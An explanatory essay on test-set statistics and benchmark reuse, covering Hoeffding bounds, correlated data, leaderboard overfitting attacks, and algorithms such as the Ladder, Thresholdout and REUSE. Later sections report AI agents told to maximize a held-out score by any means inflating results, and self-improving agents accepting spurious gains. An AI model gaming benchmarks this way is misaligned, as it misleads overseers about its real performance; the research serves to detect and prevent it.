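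When two filters are compared on the same emails, the difference between their losses on one email can be −1, 0 or 1, so the range doubles and Hoeffding's margin grows to 2.7 points. In practice the margin is often much smaller. If both filters were fixed beforehand and they disagree on only 2% of emails, the approximate margin for the difference is under 0.3 points, because their losses cancel on all the other emails. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) adds that biased estimates still rank models correctly if the bias is the same for every model. For example, three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65% keep their order if a flawed test lowers each score by ten points.

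### Why training error needs a different bound

The proof fails for the 40,000 training emails, even though they outnumber the test emails, because training used them to choose the filter. The filter's expected loss on them is therefore no longer R.

The standard repair is to prove a bound that holds for every model that training could have chosen. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, do this for a finite set F of models by adding up the chances that each one's score misleads. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is then at most 2|F|e^(−2nε²), where |F| is the number of models. With a single model this is the bound for a test set. With more models, the 95% margin becomes

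√((ln |F| + ln 40)/(2n))

A weight stored in 32 bits can take 2³² values, so ln |F| is about 22 times the number of weights. For a linear filter with four weights and a constant, trained on 40,000 emails, the margin is 3.8 points, which is still useful. With 1,000 weights and the same emails, it is 53 points. Beyond about 3,600 weights, the margin exceeds 100 points and rules out no error rate. A network with a million weights is far over that limit.

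Counting models is the crudest way to measure the range of models training could have chosen. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, cites a bound by Vapnik, which covers only support vector machines that separate their training data perfectly. Their expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors, the training examples that fix the dividing line, divided by one less than the number of training examples. A filter with 4,000 support vectors among 40,000 emails would get a figure of about 10%, however many features it used. Researchers have also found bounds sharper than counting for some neural networks, but each rests on its own analysis of the network or its training. For large networks, which can fit even random labels, the bounds are often too loose to use. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning*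 (2021), learning theory has provable guarantees, but not for the latest network architecture or for a specific dataset.

Hoeffding's bound for the test set contains no term for the model. The margin is 1.4 points whether the model has five weights or five trillion, and it would be the same for a filter that someone wrote by hand.

Unlike a test score, a training-data bound can explain why a method generalizes, and it doesn't require setting any data aside. That second advantage matters when data are scarce. Raschka recommends against using a single held-out set for small datasets. Cross-validation uses the data more fully than a single split because it rotates the held-out part, so every example is held out at some point.

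### The case for the test score as final judge

Breiman came to this view as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The false alarm rate was too high, and the project failed. For the same agency, he tried to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, using 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree built from 1,500 yes-no questions reached 95% accuracy. The two methods had little in common, but Breiman judged both on test data. He concluded that "predictive accuracy on test sets is the criterion for how good the model is."

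Breiman argued against statisticians who assumed a form for the process behind the data and then checked whether the data fitted it. In a simulation with seven variables, he found that standard checks did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. A test score measures predictions directly, so it can reveal that a model predicts poorly even if it passes such checks. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, compared with 20.6% for simply predicting that everyone would survive. The small difference made Breiman doubt the regression's account of which variables mattered.

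Breiman's own method, random forests, got 12.3% on the same patients. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Breiman averaged over 100 random splits, which reduces the effect of chance in how the patients were split, but not in which 155 patients were in the records.

Test scores also let strangers compete. In a machine learning challenge, the organizers release training data, withhold the test labels, and score every entry in the same way. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) traces this practice back four decades and cites Isabelle Guyon's view that challenges made machine learning an empirical science. A challenge can also show that nobody has succeeded. Hardt and Recht describe one from 2017 that used data on 4,242 American families. Hundreds of researchers used almost 13,000 variables, recorded up to the time the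 children were nine, to predict outcomes at age 15 such as school grades and eviction. After five months and thousands of models, the winner did hardly better than a simple baseline. The organizers could establish this without examining how any of the models worked.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt defends benchmarks more by their record than by Hoeffding's inequality. Hardt writes that statistical theory called for locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. Hardt accepts that benchmarks drove real progress anyway, but regards this as an observation made in hindsight that needs an explanation. The inequality can't explain the progress, because using test sets this way breaks one of its conditions.

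### The test emails must come from the distribution that matters

The R in Hoeffding's inequality is the risk on the distribution that produced the test set. Suppose that 90% of next year's mail resembles the test emails and 10% is of a kind the test set lacks. A filter with a risk of 2% on the old kind could have an overall error rate anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how it handles the new kind. A million more test emails from the old distribution would not narrow that range. Hardt and Recht describe generalization as doing well on more data from the same source. Distributions can change in several ways, and experiments have to measure how those changes affect scores.

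Breiman calls i.i.d. data the one assumption in the theory of such methods, and two commentators on the 2001 paper challenged this assumption. Bruce Hoadley, who described prediction methods developed at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, objected that good results on a test sample do not guarantee good results on future samples, because "things do change". The statistician David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as the future course of an epidemic. Breiman agreed with both. His answer to Hoadley was to gather data in the new conditions and use them to rebuild the model, which implies that the old test score no longer shows how well the model predicts.

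The condition applies only to the test set, so the inequality holds whatever emails the filter learns from. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that training on the test distribution is sometimes not the best policy, even when the learner uses the best efficient method for each training distribution. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

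In one version of the construction, the inputs are strings of n bits, and a secret key determines all the labels. The labels look random to anyone without the key, except on n special inputs, where each label is one bit of the key. If the test distribution gives all 2ⁿ inputs equal weight, a learner that trains on the same distribution practically never sees a special input. For n = 100, the chance is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ per example. A learner that trains only on the special inputs gets the key from their labels and can then label every input.

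This case is artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether natural ones exist. The result also depends on the limit on computing time, since a learner with unlimited time could work out the rule from a moderate number of ordinary examples. It concerns the choice of training data and does not affect the guarantee for test scores. Measuring the error of the learner that found the key would still require test inputs from the distribution of interest.

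### The test examples must be independent

Hospitals often have many images of each patient. Suppose we test a tumor-detection model on 10,000 scans, 100 from each of 100 patients. If the model errs on one scan of a patient with unusual anatomy, it will probably err on other scans of that patient. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two scans of the same patient, and assume that different patients are independent.

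If one loss has variance σ², the mean of a patient's 100 losses has variance σ²(1 + 99ρ)/100. Averaging over 100 patients divides this by another 100. With independent scans, the variance would be σ²/10,000, so the correlated scans carry as much information as

10,000/(1 + 99ρ)

independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.3, it is 10,000/30.7, or about 330.

| Correlation between losses on a patient's scans | Effective sample size | Largest 95% margin (normal approximation) |
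|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 point |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 917 | 3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 326 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice, halves the effective size. With ρ = 0.3, doubling the number of scans per patient would raise the effective size only from 326 to 329, and no number of scans from these patients could bring it above 333. Adding 100 new patients with 100 scans each would double the effective size.

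A developer who doesn't know ρ can still apply Hoeffding's inequality by treating each patient's error rate as a single observation between 0 and 1. With 100 independent patients, the margin is 13.6 points, ten times what it would be if every scan were counted as independent. Data recorded over time, which Raschka gives as a typical violation of independence, cause the same problem, and they may not divide into separate units like patients.

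### The model must not depend on the test set

The proof requires the expected loss on each test example to equal the model's risk. Training on the test emails breaks this condition completely, and weaker dependence between the model and the test set breaks it to a lesser degree. For example, a developer who looks at the test errors and adds a rule to fix three of them lowers the error count by three, but may not have made the filter any better on new email.

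Raschka therefore advises using a test set only once. He also describes a subtler link between training and test data. The Iris dataset has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. In one random split, 38 of the 50 *setosa* flowers landed in the training set, leaving 12 for the test set. A species that is overrepresented in training must then be underrepresented in testing. Raschka recommends *stratified* splitting, which keeps the proportions the same in both parts. The link arises because the dataset has a fixed number of each species. If the 150 flowers were i.i.d. draws from nature, a random split would leave the test flowers independent of the training flowers.

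Scoring many models on one test set also weakens the guarantee. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a margin of error of roughly √((log k)/n) for k models chosen independently of the n test examples. This margin grows slowly with k, but it can grow much faster when people use earlier scores to design later models.

### The average must be what matters

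Hoeffding's inequality is about an average, but some users care about rare events. Suppose an automatic braking system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet that brakes a million times a day would have about 300 failures a day. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such trials.

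That calculation also requires independent trials. If the tumor model made no errors on the 10,000 scans, the limit of 3 in 10,000 would not apply, because the scans come from only 100 patients. The model could still fail on every scan for as many as 3% of patients.

An average can also hide a model's poor performance on a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 test emails are in Welsh and the filter gets half of those wrong, those mistakes add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate. The developer can calculate the error rate for Welsh emails separately, but with only 100 emails the margin is 13.6 percentage points.

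The loss must also measure the right outcome. Hardt and Recht discuss models that predict whether a person will commit a crime. The available labels record arrests and convictions, which depend partly on whom the police watch. Even a very large test set shows only how well the model predicts those records. If the records are biased, collecting more of them improves the model's fit to the records without correcting the bias.

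### Induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

An older objection to the whole procedure comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot prove anything about unobserved cases unless one already assumes that they resemble the observed ones. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) applies this argument to test sets, since a test score is used to infer the error on unexamined cases. The computer scientist David Wolpert gave the argument a mathematical form in the *no-free-lunch theorems*.

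Suppose emails have three yes-no features, so only eight different emails exist, and the training set contains the labels of five. There are eight ways to label the remaining three. If all eight are equally likely, every filter mislabels an average of 1.5 of the three emails, including a filter that always predicts the opposite of what the training data suggest. A learning method can beat guessing on unseen emails only if some labelings are more likely than others.

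This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which holds separately for every possible labeling. If the labels of real emails had no pattern, a trained filter would misclassify about half of all new emails, and its test error would very probably be close to 50%. The theorems rule out a learning method that succeeds on every possible labeling, but a developer can still find out whether a method has succeeded on real emails, because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality comes from drawing the test emails at random, not from assumptions about their labels.

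Nickel endorses this reply for data that researchers actively collect. If they draw a large enough test set from the target distribution, they need assumptions only about the data collection, and they can use the test to check any assumption built into the model. A sceptic who believed that all labelings were equally likely would still attribute a test error of 2% to extraordinary luck and expect 50% error on emails outside the test set. Few people hold that belief, and Nickel notes that the no-free-lunch theorems have had little practical influence because they assume a world so unfavourable to learning.

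A harder problem is that nobody can sample next year's mail, so a developer has to assume that the distribution of emails will stay the same. Hume's objection still applies to that assumption. But the assumption is much narrower than a theory of how spam works, and the developer can check it later by labeling some new emails.

### When nobody controls the data collection

Nickel's own result concerns what he calls *passive* data collection, in which researchers do not sample from the target distribution. For example, a film website has ratings for the films its users chose to watch, often because the site recommended them. The site's operators want to know how well their model predicts any user's opinion of any film, but a few popular films and active users account for much of the data.

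The ratings fill some cells of a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Inferring the empty cells from the filled ones requires an assumption, and Nickel uses a common one, that the table has *rank* at most k. Roughly, this means that k traits of each film, weighted by each user's tastes, determine all the ratings. Nickel then considers every complete table that has rank at most k and agrees with the observed ratings. Each is a *possible world*, and nothing in the data favors one over another.

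Suppose k = 2, the traits are comedy and action, and the site knows every film's traits. A user has rated only one film, which has one unit of each trait, and gave it a 4. The user's tastes for comedy and action must then add up to 4, but they could be 4 and 0, or 1 and 3. A film with one unit of comedy and no action would get a 4 in the first case and a 1 in the second. Holding out some of the observed ratings as a test set can't settle which is right, because the two cases differ only in ratings the user hasn't given.

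The general condition uses the *k-core*, the data left after repeatedly removing every user and film with fewer than k remaining ratings. Nickel proves that if some users or films fall outside the k-core, the possible worlds can differ without limit in the empty cells. If all of these worlds are equally likely and every user-film pair is equally important, any estimate of a model's risk has zero probability of being within any fixed distance of the truth. This includes estimates that reweight the data to correct for how they were collected. The zero probability applies when ratings can be any real number, though Nickel also extends the analysis to bounded ratings.

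When the numbers of ratings follow a power law, as they often do in social data, the share of users who can meet the condition falls quickly as k grows. Nickel calculates this share for a distribution that matches Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings.

| Assumed rank | Largest share of users for whom a test can be valid |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Collecting more data in the same way is a slow remedy. In an example with ten million users, Nickel estimates that it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ further observations, on average, to reach a randomly chosen user once. The analysis also applies to question answering if one treats facts as a table of subjects, relations and objects and measures how well a model judges all of them, including those people seldom write about.

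To see whether the problem occurs in real data, Nickel used MovieLens 100k, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings, and constructed 100 tables of rank 50 that all reproduced the observed ratings almost exactly. For half of the missing ratings, the largest disagreement among the tables was more than 77% of the worst possible error. The typical disagreement between two tables was 23% to 49%, depending on the pair. At rank 60, a test could be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers, who had fewer ratings in the dense part of the data.

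The experiment confirms that very different tables can fit the same ratings. Whether this makes the benchmark's scores worthless depends on the choice of rank and on the decision to treat all tables of that rank as equally plausible. If about ten traits explained people's taste in films, far more users would meet the condition than at rank 50 or 60. And someone who expects tastes to be fairly regular could dismiss many of the 100 tables as absurd. Nickel replies that this expectation would itself need testing, and that the observed ratings can't test it without circular reasoning. That is a fair point, but a score that depends on an extra assumption can still carry information.

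Whether a held-out test is valid also depends on what the model is meant to predict. Nickel agrees that valid inferences remain possible for the distribution that produced the data. A site can therefore use held-out ratings to test how well its model predicts ratings for films that users will choose in the usual way, as long as those habits persist. It can't rely on the same test if it wants to recommend films its users would never have found. Nickel suggests collecting ratings where they would enlarge the k-core, for example from users with few ratings, so that a test becomes valid for more of the people it is supposed to cover.

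## What theory says about reusing a test set

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model chosen without using the test set. A developer who scores 1,000 spam filters on the same 10,000 test emails needs a margin of error that holds for all the filters at once. Its width depends on whether the developer chose the filters before or after seeing any scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose the developer wrote down all 1,000 filters before collecting the test emails. The chance that at least one score is off by more than a given margin is then at most the sum of the chances for the separate filters. This step, also used in the earlier bound for training error, is the *union bound*. For k filters and n test emails, it gives a 95% margin of √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

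| Filters fixed in advance | 95% margin with 10,000 test emails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

The developer can pick the best of the 1,000 filters and still rely on the 2.3 points, because the margin holds for every filter on the list. To keep the same margin with more filters, the test set only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of filters. The margin is wider than necessary when the filters classify most emails alike, because a test set that gives one of them a misleading score tends to do the same for the others.

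### Why seeing the scores breaks the proof

Now the developer uses the 1,000 scores to design one more filter. The scores depend on the test labels, so the new filter does too, even if the developer never saw a label. Hoeffding's inequality therefore no longer applies to it. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of what happens when people choose later analyses after seeing earlier results on the same data.

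One could still try to apply the union bound by counting every filter that the developer might have built. A score on 10,000 emails can take 10,001 values, so the 1,000 scores have up to 10,001^1,000 possible combinations, each of which could lead to a different final filter. A union bound over all of these gives a margin of 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. That margin is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how far off the last score can actually be.

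### A majority vote of coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets a high score without using the emails at all. One version, with 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 test labels, goes like this:

1. Make each classifier by flipping a coin for every email, and submit it.
2. If a classifier scores under 50%, reverse all its labels.
3. For each email, take the label that most of the 1,000 classifiers now give, and submit the result.

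The accuracy of a coin-flip classifier has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.5 percentage points here. After the reversals, every classifier scores at least 50%, and their average is √(2/π) × 0.5, or about 0.4 points, above 50%. Each one therefore has a probability of about 0.504 of getting a given test label right.

Of the 1,000 votes on a test email, about 504 are right on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or 15.8. The majority is wrong only if the count falls at least 4 below its average, which is about 0.25 standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of the vote on the test set is about

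Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%

When k is small compared with n, this is close to ½ + (1/π)√(k/n). On new emails the vote is right 50% of the time, because the coin flips have no connection with the labels. Its test score is therefore 10 points too high. That is over four times the margin for 1,000 filters fixed in advance, even though only the last submission used the scores. With 10,000 coin-flip classifiers, the vote would score about 79% on the test set.

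Blum and Hardt drop the classifiers that score under half instead of reversing them. About 500 classifiers then vote, their combined score is about 57%, and the bias still grows like √(k/n). The attack works as long as each score is accurate to within 1/√n, or one percentage point here. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop it. Kaggle also ranks the final entries on separate labels. This keeps the attack from deciding who wins, but the public leaderboard can still be wrong while the competition runs.

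The attack is weaker when there are many classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with m classes, the bias from any attack is at most on the order of the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The reusable holdout

The voting attack needs a little information about the test labels from each of many scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit that information. The developer can do anything with the training set but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called *Thresholdout*. For each model, it takes these steps:

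1. Compute the model's average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, reply only that they agree.
3. Otherwise, reply with an estimate of the true average that contains random noise.

The threshold is also noisy. A coin-flip classifier gets about half the labels right on both sets, so with a threshold of 4 points, nearly all 1,000 replies would be "they agree", and the attacker would not know which classifiers to reverse.

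The noise makes the algorithm *differentially private*, a property first defined to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of this work by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, states that if an ε-differentially private algorithm picks a model using n examples, the chance that the model's average loss on those examples is more than ε from its risk is at most 6e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.022, that chance is just under 5%. If a developer's whole exchange with the held-out set is private to that degree, the developer can use the replies in any way and still have a margin of error of 2.2 points.

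Each noisy reply uses up some privacy, which limits the number of such replies. Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the developer's models overfit the training set at most about n² times. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive queries in the worst case.

These results describe how the required test set grows, and they guarantee little for test sets of ordinary size. If the developer receives exact scores, the test set must grow in proportion to the number of adaptive queries, m. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces the required size to about √m × (log m)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2), where τ is the largest error allowed. If τ is one percentage point, 1/τ^(5/2) is 100,000. Unless the constant that the theorem leaves out is very small, 10,000 examples are too few for this guarantee,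 however few queries the developer makes.

### The Ladder

A competition needs less than an accurate score for every submission, because its leaderboard only has to show the best one so far. Blum and Hardt use this in an algorithm called the *Ladder*. The organizer chooses a step size η, and for each submission the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the submission's error on the test set.
2. If the error is lower than the best published error by more than η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η.
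3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of the leaderboard. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with step size η the published error can fall at most about 1/η times. A list of when each fall happened and the new value describes the whole history. There are therefore few enough histories to apply a union bound over every model they could lead to. With the best step size, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

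For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test examples, the exact form of the theorem gives a margin of about 16 points, with a step size of about 5 points. This margin is wider than the 10-point bias of the voting attack, so the theorem doesn't show that the Ladder is better than exact scores at that size. The Ladder's advantage appears with more submissions. With a million, the margin is only about 19 points, whereas the voting attack would get nearly every test label right on a leaderboard with exact scores.

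In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so only about seven of 1,000 coin-flip classifiers set one, and the attacker has only about seven useful votes. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 test labels and adapted it to the Ladder by keeping only the record-setters. The Ladder's score was no further off than we would expect for the luckiest of k random classifiers.

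The version of the Ladder they tested sets its step size automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best model is larger than the standard error, calculated from the differences between the two models' losses on each example. They also reran a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but doesn't test how well it protects against overfitting.

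The Ladder has to treat each participant's submissions as one sequence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M accounts, the test set size needed for an error of ε grows like M/ε³. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness, so that the guaranteed error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the test set size.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder algorithm may explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little damage. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the algorithm.

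### Description-length bounds

The proof for the Ladder uses a more general argument. If the replies from the test set fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible sequences of replies, and so at most 2^b models the developer could end up with. A union bound over these models then gives a margin of error that holds however the developer used the replies.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply this to AI agents that search for better models. After each submission, the agent learns only whether it beat the best so far. The search stops after 50 queries or seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the j-th improvement depends on the held-out data only through the positions of the other j − 1 among 49 queries. With 5,000 held-out examples and the 5% error chance split equally over seven improvements, the margin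 is

√(ln(2 × 7 × N/0.05)/10,000)

where N is the number of possible sets of positions.

| Improvement | Possible sets of positions (N) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Allowing for fourteen million possible models only doubles the margin, again because the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. Without the limit on improvements, 50 yes-or-no replies would give a margin of about 6 points.

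Bertran and colleagues tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets, including ones for image classification and language modeling. Limiting the feedback to one bit didn't slow the search in these tests. On fresh data, the agents with one-bit replies did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, held-out and fresh scores differed by at most 1.9 points, which was within the calculated margins.

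A second experiment limited how much information came out of the search. An agent that had seen full scores had its strategy condensed into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the held-out examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the held-out score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. None of these 38 inflated results could be reproduced from a prompt of up to 128 tokens. Six of the other 64 results also could not be reproduced.

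The bound assumes that the agent learns about the held-out data only from the replies. A language model trained on the same examples would have another source of information, which the count of replies does not include.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder works because new records are rare, but they are only rare when there is a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks that measure several criteria and let each user choose the weights. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second model beats the first if both criteria count equally, and the third beats both if only the second criterion counts. Each model sets a record for some choice of weights, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to release information about all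 three.

Allouah and Duchi ask how many test examples are needed to report the best score so far accurately, for every weighting a user may request, over k adaptive submissions. For a fixed accuracy, the answer for the best possible algorithm is:

- of order log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed as k grows
- of order √k, if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k

For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, though each is multiplied by an unknown constant. Between these two extremes, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

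The proof of the √k result shows how an attacker can use a leaderboard to get answers to arbitrary questions about the test set. With d criteria, there is a sequence of score profiles, exponentially long in d, in which each profile beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. The attacker gives each submission the next profile, plus a small change that depends on the question. The submission is sure to be the best so far under its weighting, so the leaderboard has to report its score, and the attacker subtracts the known profile to get the answer. Because the sequence is exponentially long, about log k criteria are enough for k questions. Earlier work had shown that answering k adaptive questions takes on the order of √k examples, so the leaderboard needs that many too. This holds even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

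These are worst cases, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They chose two models, A and B, that made different mistakes, and created thousands of *routers*, each of which sent every prompt to A or B at random. They then used the voting attack to choose between models instead of labels. A final router sent each prompt to the model that most of the successful routers had chosen.

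They compared two kinds of feedback. Under *scalar* feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only when it set a new record. Under *Pareto* feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused test data but not on held-out data.

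| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

The score gap is the largest difference, at any point during the attack, between the best published score and the best score on held-out data. In 90% of the 250 trials, the gap was no larger than the value shown. No final router ranked first on the held-out data.

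Some of each gap is ordinary sampling error, especially on LiveBench, where the reused set had only 204 examples. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence, because both attacks used the same data and routers. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback covered about 13,000 random routers per trial on average, while scalar feedback covered almost none. Requiring larger improvements before releasing anything helped only partly. With a minimum improvement of half a point on HELM Capabilities, 66.8% of trials still produced a false winner under Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% under scalar feedback.

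The attack shows that detailed leaderboards are vulnerable to someone who sets out to exploit them. Ordinary developers don't submit random routers, and 32,768 submissions is about 18 times the total from all 200 teams in the photo competition. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. But their result weakens the Ladder as an explanation for why reused test sets stay reliable, at least for benchmarks where people compare models on many tasks.

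### Systems that improve themselves against a benchmark

Some AI agents now propose changes to their own code or prompts, test them on a fixed benchmark, and keep those that score better. This loop can reuse a test set hundreds of times without human involvement. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a method called REUSE that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't a real improvement.

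In each round the agent proposes K candidates, and REUSE compares each one with the current version on the same n tasks. It counts only the tasks where exactly one of the two succeeds. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these with a probability of at most ½, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that it would win at least as many as it did. REUSE accepts a candidate only if this chance is below a strict limit. If several qualify, it takes the one with the largest gain. It tells the agent which candidate won, if any, but not the scores.

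The limit comes from counting histories. If REUSE has accepted p changes before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which this happened, and K^p ways to choose the winning candidates. Each history determines the next K candidates without any further use of the test set. REUSE therefore gives each comparison an error chance of

α × w × v/(C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1))

where w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). Added up over all rounds, histories and candidates, these chances come to at most α. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

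The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be detected. Suppose each round has eight candidates and 10,000 tasks, and the two versions being compared differ on 10% of the tasks. By Sun and colleagues' approximation, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 points in the first round. In round 50, after three accepted changes, the improvement has to be about 2.6 points.

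Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a dataset of forest types, where a small language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. They ran each method 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000. When checked on 50,000 separate examples, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by methods that kept whatever scored better were false steps, while REUSE made none. With 2,000 test examples, REUSE's final classifier was 7.02 points better than the starting one, compared with 7.04 for always keeping the best-scoring candidate.

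Those results are nearly equal, so the false steps did little lasting harm in this task. A simpler correction, which ignores adaptivity and divides the allowed chance of error equally among all 1,600 comparisons, also made no false steps, but it gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples. REUSE probably did better because it allows a much larger chance of error in the early rounds, when big improvements are still available. The experiment therefore supports the way REUSE distributes the chance of error across rounds, but it doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to prevent false steps on this dataset.

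## Experiments in which training loss and test performance come apart

The theorems so far limit how much training loss and test performance can differ, but the limits are often so wide that only experiments can show what happens in an ordinary training run. Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Random guessing is right 10% of the time.

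### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result, using the same settings as for the true labels. The random labels were unrelated to the images, so learning them could not help the networks on the test set. In the runs below, the researchers also turned off *regularization*, the usual methods for discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely.

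| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Training accuracy is practically the same in all six runs, while test accuracy ranges from 10% to 86%. A developer who saw only the training scores could not tell the best network from the worst, or notice that half the runs used random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

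The result also holds at a larger scale. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. An Inception network trained on these images with random labels fitted 95.2% of the labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. With two common regularizers turned on, the network still fitted 91.2%.

This explains why the bounds on test error that theorists derive from training error are so loose for such networks. If a bound depends only on the architecture, the number of images and the training error, it is the same for the true labels as for the random ones. It has to allow a test error of 90% for the random labels, so it can't rule out 90% for the true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the set of models these networks can effectively reach is not simple, although the networks generalize well on natural data.

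Explaining test performance therefore requires knowing which of the many perfect fits training finds. For linear models that start from zero, gradient descent finds the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 1.2% from such a fit, with no regularization. But small weights are only part of the explanation, because when they preprocessed the images, test error halved to 0.6% while the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of squares) rose from about 220 to 390.

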